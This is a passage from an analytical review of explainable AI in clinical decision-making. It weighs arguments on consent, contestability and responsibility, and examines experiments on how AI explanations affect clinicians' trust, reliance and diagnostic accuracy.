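The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Babic and colleagues oppose making post-hoc explanations compulsory, while Hatherley and colleagues argue that such explanations are useful, and a regulator could accept both positions.

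### Consent and the patient's values

The arguments so far are mostly about getting the right answer. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025, first appeared in 2019) accepts that if only medical outcomes mattered, AI's opacity would be no worse than other gaps in medical knowledge. But medicine also involves relationships between people, and opacity can leave patients without answers to important questions about their treatment.

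The ethicist Rosalind McDougall raised a related worry in 2019 about systems that recommend treatments. If a system ranks cancer treatments by how long patients survive, a woman who would rather have six good months at home than a year of hospital visits might get a recommendation that conflicts with her values. If the ranking doesn't show what it is based on, she and her doctor may take it for a purely medical judgment. Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that doctors who can't understand a recommendation can't give patients what they need to share in the decision. Bjerring later co-wrote the defence of post-hoc explanations.

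Opponents reply that consent has always required patients to know the risks and benefits of a treatment, not its mechanism. Durán and Jongsma attribute the problem with rankings to a lack of choice rather than opacity, and want the system to show several suitable treatments along with their risks and side effects. Blackman and Veerapen point out that patients already consent to treatment for illnesses whose cause nobody can identify.

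These replies mostly work for the cancer ranking. The woman needs to know what each treatment would be like and that the ranking is based on survival, which takes one sentence of system-level information to explain. The replies work less well if she asks why the tool classified her as having cancer. A doctor who can't find the cause of an illness can still say which causes she ruled out and how, but a doctor relying on a black box can only report how often it is right.

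### Contesting a decision

Ploug and Holm argued in 2020 that the purpose of explanation is to let patients contest a diagnosis. In their view, patients need to know how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the staff. Good documentation could provide much of this information even for a black box.

The argument for explanation is stronger when a tool helps ration care. Babic and colleagues make an exception to their own position for a system that uses predicted kidney damage to decide who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an intelligible model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate, because fairness requires clear reasons set in advance. *“Just” accuracy?* also argues that fair procedures require explainability when hospitals allocate scarce resources. A patient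 who doubts a cancer diagnosis can have a biopsy, but no test can show that she should have had the dialysis machine, so she needs to know the reasons for the refusal to challenge it.

Blackman and Veerapen answer that a person can make the final decision and explain it. This works if the person has reasons independent of the model. If a committee nearly always follows the model's ranking, the real reason for its decision is that the model ranked the patient ninth, and the committee can't explain why.

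The citizens' jury results fit this view poorly, since 33 of 36 jurors chose the unexplained system for matching kidneys. The jurors may have thought of a match as something a computer gets right or wrong, rather than as a choice between patients with competing claims.

### Responsibility for harm

Some critics argue that a doctor can't be responsible for a result she doesn't understand, which could leave nobody responsible when the result harms a patient. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners without being able to explain fully how the scanners work. In their view, doctors need enough understanding and control to use the machine properly.

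The comparison with scanners is only partly convincing, because a scanner produces an image for a radiologist to interpret, while a recommendation to discharge a patient is already an interpretation. Still, people can blame a hospital for installing an untested tool, or a doctor for ignoring obvious symptoms, without an explanation of the recommendation.

Explanation matters more when the aim is to prevent another death. If a patient dies after the tool wrongly recommends discharge, investigators need to know what caused the error. Babic and colleagues accept that intelligible models generally make mistakes easier to trace, but warn that a post-hoc explanation could obscure the cause because it only approximates what the model did.

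### A higher standard than for doctors

Doctors' reasoning is partly opaque too. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can say why, and the reasons she gives later may be a rationalisation. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2018), London writes that professionals routinely overestimate their ability to diagnose and predict, and undervalue statistical methods. A hospital that trusts doctors' unexplained hunches but rejects a more accurate tool because it is unexplained seems to apply a double standard.

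*AI in Cardiac Imaging* accepts that the brain is a black box but notes that people can question a doctor about her decision. Her answers can reveal that she hadn't seen the latest scan, even though they may not describe what happened in her brain.

Cinà and colleagues argue that AI needs more oversight than other medical interventions because it can be biased, lose reliability when its inputs change, rely on spurious patterns, and spread quickly. Doctors have versions of the first three faults, so rapid spread seems the most important difference. A doctor's faults affect her own patients, while a model's can affect patients in every hospital that uses it. This difference in scale justifies a higher standard for AI, but it is as much a reason for more testing as for more explanation.

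### A 90% cure rate

In 2020 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. If those rates are all anyone knows, the AI is clearly the better choice, because it would cure 100 more patients out of every 1,000.

The answer can change with more information about how the AI and the human each fail. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 patients have a rare type of tumour that the AI handles badly, while the human handles the rare and common types equally well.

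| Who operates | Cured, common tumours (900 patients) | Cured, rare tumours (100 patients) | Total cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for everyone | 880 | 20 | 900 |
| Human for everyone | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| AI for common tumours, human for rare ones | 880 | 80 | 960 |

A patient with a rare tumour who relied on the overall rates would choose a 20% chance of a cure over an 80% chance. Testing can prevent this if the records identify the tumour type and someone compares results by type. If the AI's failures depend on something nobody thought to examine, an explanation may provide the first clue.

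The AI's 90% cure rate may also come from other hospitals. Suppose it might cure only 50% of patients here, perhaps because the scanners are different, but would otherwise cure 90%. It is still a better choice than an alternative that cures 80%, unless the chance of the lower rate is above one in four. Local testing could show which rate applies, but the first patients would have to decide before the results were in.

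The cure rate also doesn't show what happens to the patients who aren't cured. If 60 of the 100 patients the AI fails to cure die during surgery, compared with 20 of the 200 the human fails to cure, a patient who most wants to survive the next few months could reasonably choose the human. She needs the cure rates and the surgical death rates to make that choice, but she doesn't need to know how the AI works.

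In practice, a doctor would probably supervise the AI and take over when she disagreed with its plan. Suppose explanations let her identify 40 of the 100 patients the AI would fail to cure, and she cures 80% of the patients she takes over. That adds 32 cures. But if the explanations also lead her to take over 200 patients whom the AI would have cured, she fails to cure 40 of them, and the hospital cures eight fewer patients than it would have without the explanations.

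## Trust and appropriate reliance

In the last example, eight fewer patients were cured because the explanations led the doctor to overrule the AI too often. They could also have led her to overrule it too rarely. Asking her how much she trusted the AI would not have revealed either problem.

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a tool's advice is good enough to act on, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on it. A doctor can have one without the other. A doctor who trusts the ward system's advice to transfer the 71-year-old woman to intensive care may still keep her on the ward because intensive care has no free bed. A doctor who distrusts the advice may transfer her anyway, for fear of blame if she dies. Whether reliance is appropriate depends on whether the AI is right, which neither doctor knows yet.

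Kelly and colleagues, who interviewed the Danish psychologists mentioned earlier, distinguish two kinds of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from understanding a tool's reasoning and finding it sensible, and extrinsic trust comes from the tool's test results or track record. Explanations mainly build intrinsic trust. Either kind can be misplaced, since a plausible explanation may not reflect how the tool reached its recommendation, and a good record at one hospital may not hold at another.

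Greater trust in AI recommendations helps patients when it leads a doctor to accept correct advice that she would otherwise have rejected, but it harms them when the advice is wrong. A study that reports only that explanations raised trust therefore doesn't show whether they helped patients.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Two rates describe what a doctor does when she and the AI disagree. The switch rate is the share of cases in which she changes to the AI's answer when her first answer is wrong and the AI is right. The hold rate is the share in which she keeps her first answer when it is right and the AI is wrong. Ideally both would be 100%. A doctor who always follows the AI has a switch rate of 100% and a hold rate of 0%, and one who ignores it has the reverse.

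Suppose a doctor and an AI each assess 100 patients. A cautious doctor has switch and hold rates of 65% each, while a trusting doctor has a switch rate of 80% and a hold rate of 35%.

| First answers | Cases | Cautious doctor ends up right | Trusting doctor ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Only the AI right | 20 | 13 | 16 |
| Only the doctor right | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
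| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79.5 | 79.5 |

Each doctor is right in 70 cases without the AI and in an average of 79.5 with it, so a study that measured only accuracy would rate them equal. But the trusting doctor harms nearly twice as many patients by giving up a correct answer to follow wrong advice, which she does in 6.5 cases, compared with 3.5 for the cautious doctor. The cautious doctor more often keeps her own wrong answer despite correct advice, in seven cases compared with four.

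Which doctor is safer depends on how serious the errors are. If the AI's mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary scans and the doctor's own mistakes are mostly missed cancers, the trusting doctor is safer. Both doctors are right slightly less often than someone who always follows the AI, which would give the right answer in 80 cases. A doctor with a switch rate of 80% would need a hold rate above 40% to beat that.

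The trusting doctor is also more vulnerable if the AI gets worse. Suppose a new analyser makes the tool less accurate, so that only the AI is right in 10 cases and only the doctor is right in 20. With the same rates as before, the cautious doctor still gets 79.5 cases right. The trusting doctor gets 75 right, five fewer than she would alone.

If an explanation turned the cautious doctor into the trusting one, a study would find higher trust and unchanged accuracy. To see what had changed, researchers would have to record each doctor's answer before showing her the AI's. Otherwise, when she gives a wrong answer after wrong advice, they can't know whether she would have made the same mistake alone. They would also need many cases, because only 10 of the 100 test the hold rate, and a doctor who reads 20 cases would see two of those on average.

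*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) uses a simpler check, comparing physicians' trust with whether the AI was correct. A physician counted as trusting a system on a case if she ranked it first for reliance. With a language model that could use tools, physicians trusted a wrong answer in 49 cases and distrusted a right one in five. Over-reliance was the more common error, but the rankings don't show what the physicians would have decided on their own.

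### What raises and lowers trust

Much of the research on explanations measures trust rather than appropriate reliance. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, reviewed ten studies with practising clinicians. Explanations raised trust in five studies and had no clear effect in three. In the other two, they could raise or lower trust, depending on factors such as how complex and coherent the explanations were. In a later review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, trust or confidence rose in 24 of 33 assessments and the results were mixed in seven. In one of the other two, trust fell because the explanations highlighted the wrong places.

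The individual studies are weak. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as moderate or higher in all ten. One study had two physicians, and another did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. The largest surveyed 295 physicians in Taiwan and found that those who considered an AI's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. Explanations may create trust, but people may also find a tool easier to understand once they trust it.

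None of the ten studies tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate. Naiseh and colleagues, who ran two of them, came closest. In their study of chemotherapy prescribing, 41 doctors and pharmacists accepted recommendations more readily when they came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes the same pattern for almost all types of explanation.

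The team's earlier interviews suggest why. Some clinicians skipped the explanations because they were complex, seemed redundant or slowed the decision. Others read them only to confirm what they already thought. An explanation can't expose an error to a clinician who skips it or reads it only for confirmation.

Results may differ between studies partly because researchers worded their questions about trust differently. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists some questions about whether the explanation increased participants' trust in the model's predictions, and others about whether participants trusted a prediction enough to use it in a decision. A doctor could easily answer yes to the first and no to the second.

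Clinicians' trust in an AI seems to depend more on whether they agree with it than on whether it explains itself. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI's diagnoses by an average of 17.5%. But average trust was 57% higher when clinicians agreed with the diagnosis (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.8). A doctor has reason to doubt a tool that contradicts her, but this pattern means that trust was highest in the cases where it could make the least difference to the diagnosis.

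*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) compared doctors with students who had no medical expertise. Doctors based their trust on whether an explanation matched their own knowledge, while the students tended to use a score for how faithful it was to the model. One student used the score because they "didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct". The students knew far less about the images, but the score was better evidence about the model than a match with medical knowledge.

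It is less clear whether clinicians care more about explanations or about accuracy. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, found that 79% of clinicians agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable and accurate insights. The paper interprets the gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency rather than on assumed reliability. The two figures don't really show this, because one measures whether clinicians think understanding AI increases trust and the other measures whether they think AI is accurate now. It would have been fairer to also ask whether proof of accuracy increases trust.

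When Cadena-Yanez and colleagues compared the options directly, clinical validation ranked ahead of explainability, as described earlier. They also found that participants trusted AI more for administrative tasks than for clinical decisions, regardless of their experience with it. Familiarity may also raise trust. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), one participant felt a little more confident "by the third time". Three uses are enough to learn the interface, but far too few to judge how often the advice is wrong.

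### What clinicians say and what they do

Clinicians often say that they would put their own judgment first. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 687 of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgment should prevail when it conflicts with that of a well-tested and accurate algorithm. Only 70 agreed that the algorithm's should. A doctor who took the majority view literally would ignore the AI whenever it could help, and would be right in 70 of the 100 cases above.

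Clinicians behave quite differently in experiments. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong for two of the eight. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

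The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI. But wrong advice made their diagnoses less accurate, and its supposed source made no significant difference. A survey of these radiologists would have suggested that they were wary of AI, but they were no more resistant to its errors than to a colleague's.

Individual physicians varied a lot. Each received wrong advice on two cases. Of the radiologists, 28% misdiagnosed both cases and 28% got both right. Of the other physicians, 42% misdiagnosed both and 17% got both right. With only two cases per physician, some of this variation is probably luck. The researchers also didn't record what participants would have said without advice, so we don't know how often physicians kept a correct diagnosis despite wrong advice. Some of the X-rays were hard, and a physician who missed a collapsed lung might have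 missed it without the advice too.

Participants were less confident in their diagnosis when it was wrong. Gaube and colleagues think a tool that clearly showed its uncertainty might help, because it could reinforce some doubt the physician already has. They also suggest giving advice only on request, since a physician who sees a diagnosis first may look mainly for signs that confirm it.

In the interviews for *Nothing works without the doctor*, a large proportion of physicians wanted to complete their own assessment first and then use the system's recommendation to question it. When they could no longer follow the system's reasoning, they often went back to their own view. This protects patients from bad advice, but it also leads physicians to reject good advice that is hard to explain. Requiring users to commit to a hypothesis before they see the AI's output may reduce over-reliance, according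 to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*.

### When outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors stop relying on a tool once they see that it is wrong. The 223 participants, recruited through the online research platform Prolific, said they were doctors. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

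The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each patient group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct judgment |
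|---|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments the doctors treated the "highly sensitive" patients far more often and thought the drug worked better for them. They also thought the useless drug worked.

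The doctors may have missed the error in the AI's labels because they had acted on those labels. With the effective drug, an average doctor treated about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the other 30, so she would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. That difference would have made the labels look right. To find the error, she would have had to compare only the patients she treated, who recovered equally often in both groups.

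The doctors' mistake is harder to excuse in the second experiment. The average doctor left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and about 13 of them would have recovered anyway. These untreated patients gave the doctor evidence that the drug did nothing.

After the first experiment, the doctors rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Neither these ratings nor their general attitudes to AI predicted how often they gave the drug or how closely they followed the labels. The radiologists' stated views of the AI also did not reliably predict how they used its advice.

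The doctors in the study may have been deferring to labels in general rather than to AI in particular, since members of the public had made the same mistakes in an earlier version that didn't attribute the labels to an AI. Following a label is also reasonable at first when a doctor knows nothing about the disease, and the researchers didn't say whether anyone had tested the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of the deference may have been sensible, but this justifies the early treatment decisions better than the final judgments, which the doctors made after seeing 60 outcomes.

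Real patients offer clues that a label doesn't, such as their history and other illnesses. But feedback is usually slower and less complete than it was here. A family doctor may never learn what happened to a patient she referred. If doctors miss a pattern even when they see every outcome right away, a hospital can't count on them to notice that a tool has become unreliable, so it needs someone to collect and compare the outcomes.

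### Showing how reliable the tool is

The hospital could then show clinicians the results. Blackman and Veerapen quote the view that clinicians don't need an in-depth explanation of each recommendation if they are satisfied that the tool is accurate and reliable. It is less clear what they should see instead, because a tool's reliability can differ between patients.

Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, compared several ways of presenting it, though not with clinicians. Their participants, 272 US adults also from Prolific, saw details such as age, education and working hours for 40 people and judged whether each earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI was right about 32 of the 40.

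| What participants saw | Average share correct |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Its prediction, and that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its prediction and its confidence in that prediction | 82.5% |
| Its prediction and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the groups that saw the AI's confidence or its accuracy for similar people did significantly better than the group with no AI. To calculate accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree on the AI's past mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups, and participants saw the AI's accuracy for the relevant group. For example, the screen might show an accuracy of 80% overall and 82.5% for similar individuals.

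It makes sense that overall accuracy helped so little, because it is the same for every case and so can't help anyone decide when to overrule the AI. At most, people who are right less than 80% of the time can learn from it that they would do better to always follow the AI, which would have scored 80%. They can use a figure that varies by case to decide when to make exceptions.

The improvement was still small. The best group got 33 of 40 right, one more than the AI alone. The figures could also mislead participants. The researchers chose the cases so that, in half of the AI's errors, both its confidence and its accuracy for similar people were above 80%. In those cases, participants who saw either figure were more likely to follow the wrong prediction than those who saw only the prediction. In the other half, where the figures were low, they were less likely to follow it.

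*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by five researchers including Gurney and Behzad, draws lessons for physicians from what appears to be the same experiment. It concludes that showing the AI's performance on similar past cases improved decisions and that stating its overall accuracy did not, which fits the table. It adds that information about similar cases was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper, where the same information made people more likely to follow confident errors. People who saw it followed slightly fewer of these errors than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference was not statistically significant.

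The results may not apply to doctors, who know much more about their patients than these participants knew about strangers' incomes. A doctor could use the confidence figures better, because she can combine a warning with what she sees at the bedside, but she might also ignore them. In the melanoma study, clinicians' average trust was almost the same when the AI's confidence was high (6.95) as when it was low (6.96). Participants in the income study also learned after every answer whether they were right, so they could judge how reliable the figures were.

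A hospital may also have few similar patients to report on, so the screen should show how many patients the figure is based on. Even a well-founded figure can't reveal an error in one patient's record, such as a lactate result that belongs to someone else, but an explanation that linked to the laboratory result might.

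## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An explanation can improve a doctor's decision by exposing an error, such as the misfiled lactate result, or worsen it by making a wrong recommendation look well founded. To find out which effect is larger, researchers need to compare clinicians who use an AI with explanations to clinicians who use the same AI without them.

Many studies compare AI plus an explanation with no AI. That comparison can help a hospital decide whether to buy a tool, but any improvement could come entirely from the AI's prediction.

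### Separating the explanation from the prediction

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. The surgeons worked first alone (82.5% accuracy), then with an AI's prediction (87.7%), and finally with the prediction and a saliency map (88.5%). The apparent benefit of the saliency map therefore depends on the comparison, because accuracy with it was 6 percentage points higher than when the surgeons worked alone but only 0.8 points higher than with the prediction.

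*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the 2026 review mentioned earlier, counts this as a positive result because accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%. But 5.2 of those 6 percentage points came from the prediction alone, and the 0.8-point gain after the saliency map was shown was not statistically significant. When the map led surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

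An experiment also has to include wrong advice. Suppose an explanation raises doctors' accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 20 points when the AI is wrong. If the AI is right 90% of the time, doctors gain 1.6 points overall. If it is right 80% of the time, they lose 0.8 points. A study that showed only correct advice would report a gain of 4 points in both cases.

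Small effects are also hard to detect. If every decision were independent, researchers would need about 16,000 decisions in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 88% to 89%. The neurosurgeons made 875 decisions at each stage. Having the same people read the same scans each time reduces the number needed, but most studies are still too small to rule out a modest benefit or harm.

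### Accurate and biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the main experiments, a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

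Each participant first assessed two patients without AI, then six with it. The AI model was reasonably accurate for three of the six and deliberately biased for the other three. A biased model might, for example, predict pneumonia whenever a patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the predictions alone or with heat maps of the X-ray regions behind them.

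Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps added about 1.5 points with the accurate model and recovered 2.3 points with the biased one. The confidence interval for the biased model's difference runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have had no effect with that model. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left participants about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

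This test favoured explanations in one respect, because the biased model's heat maps could highlight parts of the X-ray unrelated to the diagnosis. Participants who recognised this as a warning could have ignored the prediction, but few seem to have done so, perhaps because each saw only three such cases and had no reason to suspect a bias. By contrast, the researchers who found that the COVID-19 models relied on side markers had thousands of images and were looking for faults.

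### Melanoma and intensive care

The melanoma experiment discussed earlier, by Chanda and colleagues (2024), used the same three stages as the neurosurgeon study. The 116 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an AI that also used dermatologists' terms to name the features it relied on and marked them on the image. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with the explanations added. The last increase was not statistically significant, although the explanations clearly increased the clinicians' trust in the AI.

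These explanations were much closer than heat maps to what clinicians say they want. The result is more discouraging because poor design can't easily explain it.

Unlike diagnosis, many treatment decisions have no right answer. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues asked 86 intensive care doctors to choose doses of two drugs for patients with sepsis. Each doctor assessed 16 patients under four conditions: with no extra information, with the doses other doctors had prescribed, with an AI's suggested dose, and with the suggested dose plus a simple feature attribution.

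The AI's suggestions substantially changed the doses doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase the effect. Whether doctors said the explanations were useful did not predict whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions.

The study measured influence rather than quality, so it can't show whether the doctors chose better doses. But the explanations barely affected what doctors prescribed, which suggests that this kind of explanation can do little to improve or worsen prescribing.

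### Which explanation, and for which advice

Two experiments with chest X-rays found larger effects, but neither fully answers the question. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues showed X-rays and AI advice to 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Some saw local explanations, which marked the part of the X-ray that mattered, and others saw global explanations, which showed typical images from earlier cases.

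| AI advice | Accuracy with local explanations | Accuracy with global explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Local explanations helped physicians accept good advice. Neither kind of explanation protected them from bad advice, and they were wrong in about three-quarters of the cases where the AI was wrong. Taken at face value, the figures imply that physicians would do better with local explanations than with the other kind as long as the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. But nobody in the experiment saw the AI's advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind was better than none.

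In the other experiment, reported in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube and colleagues varied whether the advice came with a mark on the X-ray. Physicians were most accurate when the advice included the mark and they believed it came from an AI. Those who weren't radiologists benefited most.

This is the right comparison, but as the title says, all the advice was correct. A mark that helps an emergency physician find a collapsed lung might equally persuade her to mistake a skin fold for one. The study shows that explanations can help people accept good advice, but appropriate reliance also requires rejecting bad advice.

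### Sleep scorers checking their work

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest benefits from explanations. Its participants were eight professionals who score overnight sleep recordings. They marked arousals, brief disturbances in brain activity that help doctors diagnose conditions such as sleep apnoea.

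Each scorer worked on four recordings. For two, the AI's suggestions were available from the start. For the other two, the scorer finished alone and then used the suggestions to check the work. In each pair, one recording came with suggestions only, and the other also came with explanations, which included the signals behind each suggestion, the AI's confidence and the threshold it used.

Explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers checked finished work. This figure comes from dividing the scorers' F1 score by the F1 score of the AI working alone on the same recording.

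| When scorers saw the AI's suggestions | Explanations | AI alone | Scorers with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After scoring alone | No | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| After scoring alone | Yes | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| From the start | No | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| From the start | Yes | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.84 |

The scorers' own F1 rose from 0.52 to 0.59, or about 13%. The rest of the 30% is because the AI did worse on the recording that came with explanations. Dividing by the AI's score makes sense if a recording's difficulty affects the AI and people equally, but nobody can check that with one recording per condition. When the suggestions were available from the start, scorers did slightly worse with explanations than without them (0.54 versus 0.58).

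Another problem is that these scores measure correctness by agreement with the hospital's original markings, and the AI had learned from markings in the same dataset. A scorer who accepted more of the AI's suggestions would therefore tend to score higher, whether or not the suggestions were right.

Kraft and colleagues also built a second standard from the markings on which several people agreed. Against that standard, the scorers' average F1 was 0.57 both before and after they saw the AI's suggestions. With the suggestions, they found more of the arousals (84%, up from 69%), but a smaller share of their markings were correct (44%, down from 51%). On average, they couldn't tell the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. They also added more markings when the suggestions came with explanations, which fits the idea that explanations made the AI more persuasive rather than easier to check.

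This second standard is also unreliable, because the scorers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict. Explanations may have made their scoring more consistent with the hospital's, which is somewhat useful when different scorers would otherwise give the same patient different results. The evidence that explanations made the scoring more accurate is much weaker. Even so, seven of the eight said they would use the system with minor changes or none.

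### A copilot compared with no AI

*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool called AICare with 16 participants from kidney and obstetric departments in China, including nurses and medical students. The tool plots a patient's risk over successive visits, lists the inputs that contributed most, and adds a summary written by a language model. Participants estimated the risk that a dialysis patient would die within a year, or that a pregnant woman would give birth early. They assessed five patients with AICare and five with a plain display of the records.

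The eight participants from one kidney department were right in 29 of 40 judgments with AICare and 25 of 40 without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.62). The AI alone was right about eight of the ten patients they assessed.

Other measures changed more clearly. Average confidence rose from 3.29 to 3.71 out of 5, and perceived workload fell from 47.5 to 41.6 out of 100. The study doesn't establish that accuracy also rose, so it's unclear whether the added confidence is a benefit.

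The comparison can't isolate the effect of the explanations, because participants with AICare had a prediction, an explanation and interactive charts, while the others had none of these. A chart of a patient's test results over time might reduce workload without any AI. The researchers could have separated these effects by giving some participants the charts alone and others the charts with an unexplained prediction.

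### Two reviews, two counts

The imaging review covers 51 studies, with a median of ten clinicians. Of the 34 that explicitly measured decisions, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. Taken at face value, these results are strong evidence that explanations improve clinicians' decisions.

However, the imaging review included studies that compared explained AI with either unexplained AI or no AI, and it counted their results together. The 23 positive results therefore can't all be evidence that explanations help, and the one from the neurosurgeon study clearly isn't. Two other positive results came from before-and-after studies, one with nine clinicians and the other with four.

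The better studies in the review are less encouraging. Of the eight it rated as having a low risk of bias, two directly test whether adding explanations to an AI makes clinicians more accurate. One is the neurosurgeon study. In the other, by Rezaeian and colleagues (2025), 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, and were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest AI display. Another low-risk study, a randomised experiment with 118 people who were not medical experts, compared explanations with one another. Counterfactual explanations scored higher than two kinds of saliency map on trust and satisfaction.

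The second review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), is a later version of the review cited at the start and includes only studies with at least 30 health professionals. Thirteen of those studies measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that participants performed worse with explained AI than with unexplained AI.

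The imaging review counts the neurosurgeon study as an improvement, while the review by Jackson and colleagues counts it as no effect. "No effect" is the right classification for judging explanations, and a few more reclassifications like this could noticeably change the imaging review's total.

Even the five improvements in the second review should be interpreted with some caution. One comes from the experiment by Prinster and colleagues, which had no group that received AI advice without explanations. Another comes from the 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues, which included no wrong advice. A third comes from a study by Senoner and colleagues (2024), which did compare AI advice with and without explanations and found that explanations led people to accept more correct advice. But according to the review, it is also one of three studies in which explanations worsened performance when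 the AI was wrong.

The experiments suggest that adding an explanation usually changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most. Gains tend to be larger when the advice is correct or when the comparison is with decisions made without AI.

### Why explanations might help or harm

An explanation can prompt a doctor to look again. One physician, who normally paid most attention to albumin and potassium, said AICare's emphasis on sodium and parathyroid hormone "opened up my thinking". The marks in the 2023 X-ray experiment may have worked similarly, by showing physicians where to look.

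Looking again is most valuable when the AI is wrong, but the evidence that explanations help in those cases is poor. In a 2024 eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues found that physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) studied 2,760 mammogram decisions by 92 radiologists and found that heat maps, with or without numerical details, did not make the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so flaws in an explanation method can't account for the failure.

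Doctors may also take an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. A doctor who sees that an AI can give reasons may assume the reasons are good, as she might with a confident colleague. In a study by Gallée and colleagues (2024), explanations made the six participants more confident in the AI's predictions, whether correct or incorrect, which fits this account. A study of specialist optometrists by Carmichael and colleagues (2024) fits it too. Jackson and colleagues list that study among those in which explanations increased trust and as one of the two in which they worsened performance.

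An explanation can also make a doctor wary of the AI when the reasons it gives are visibly bad. In two of the studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, clinicians trusted the AI less when it explained incorrect advice. AICare's written summary once cited digestive disease as a risk although the patient's record showed none, and a chief physician said doctors can't trust a conclusion that contradicts common sense.

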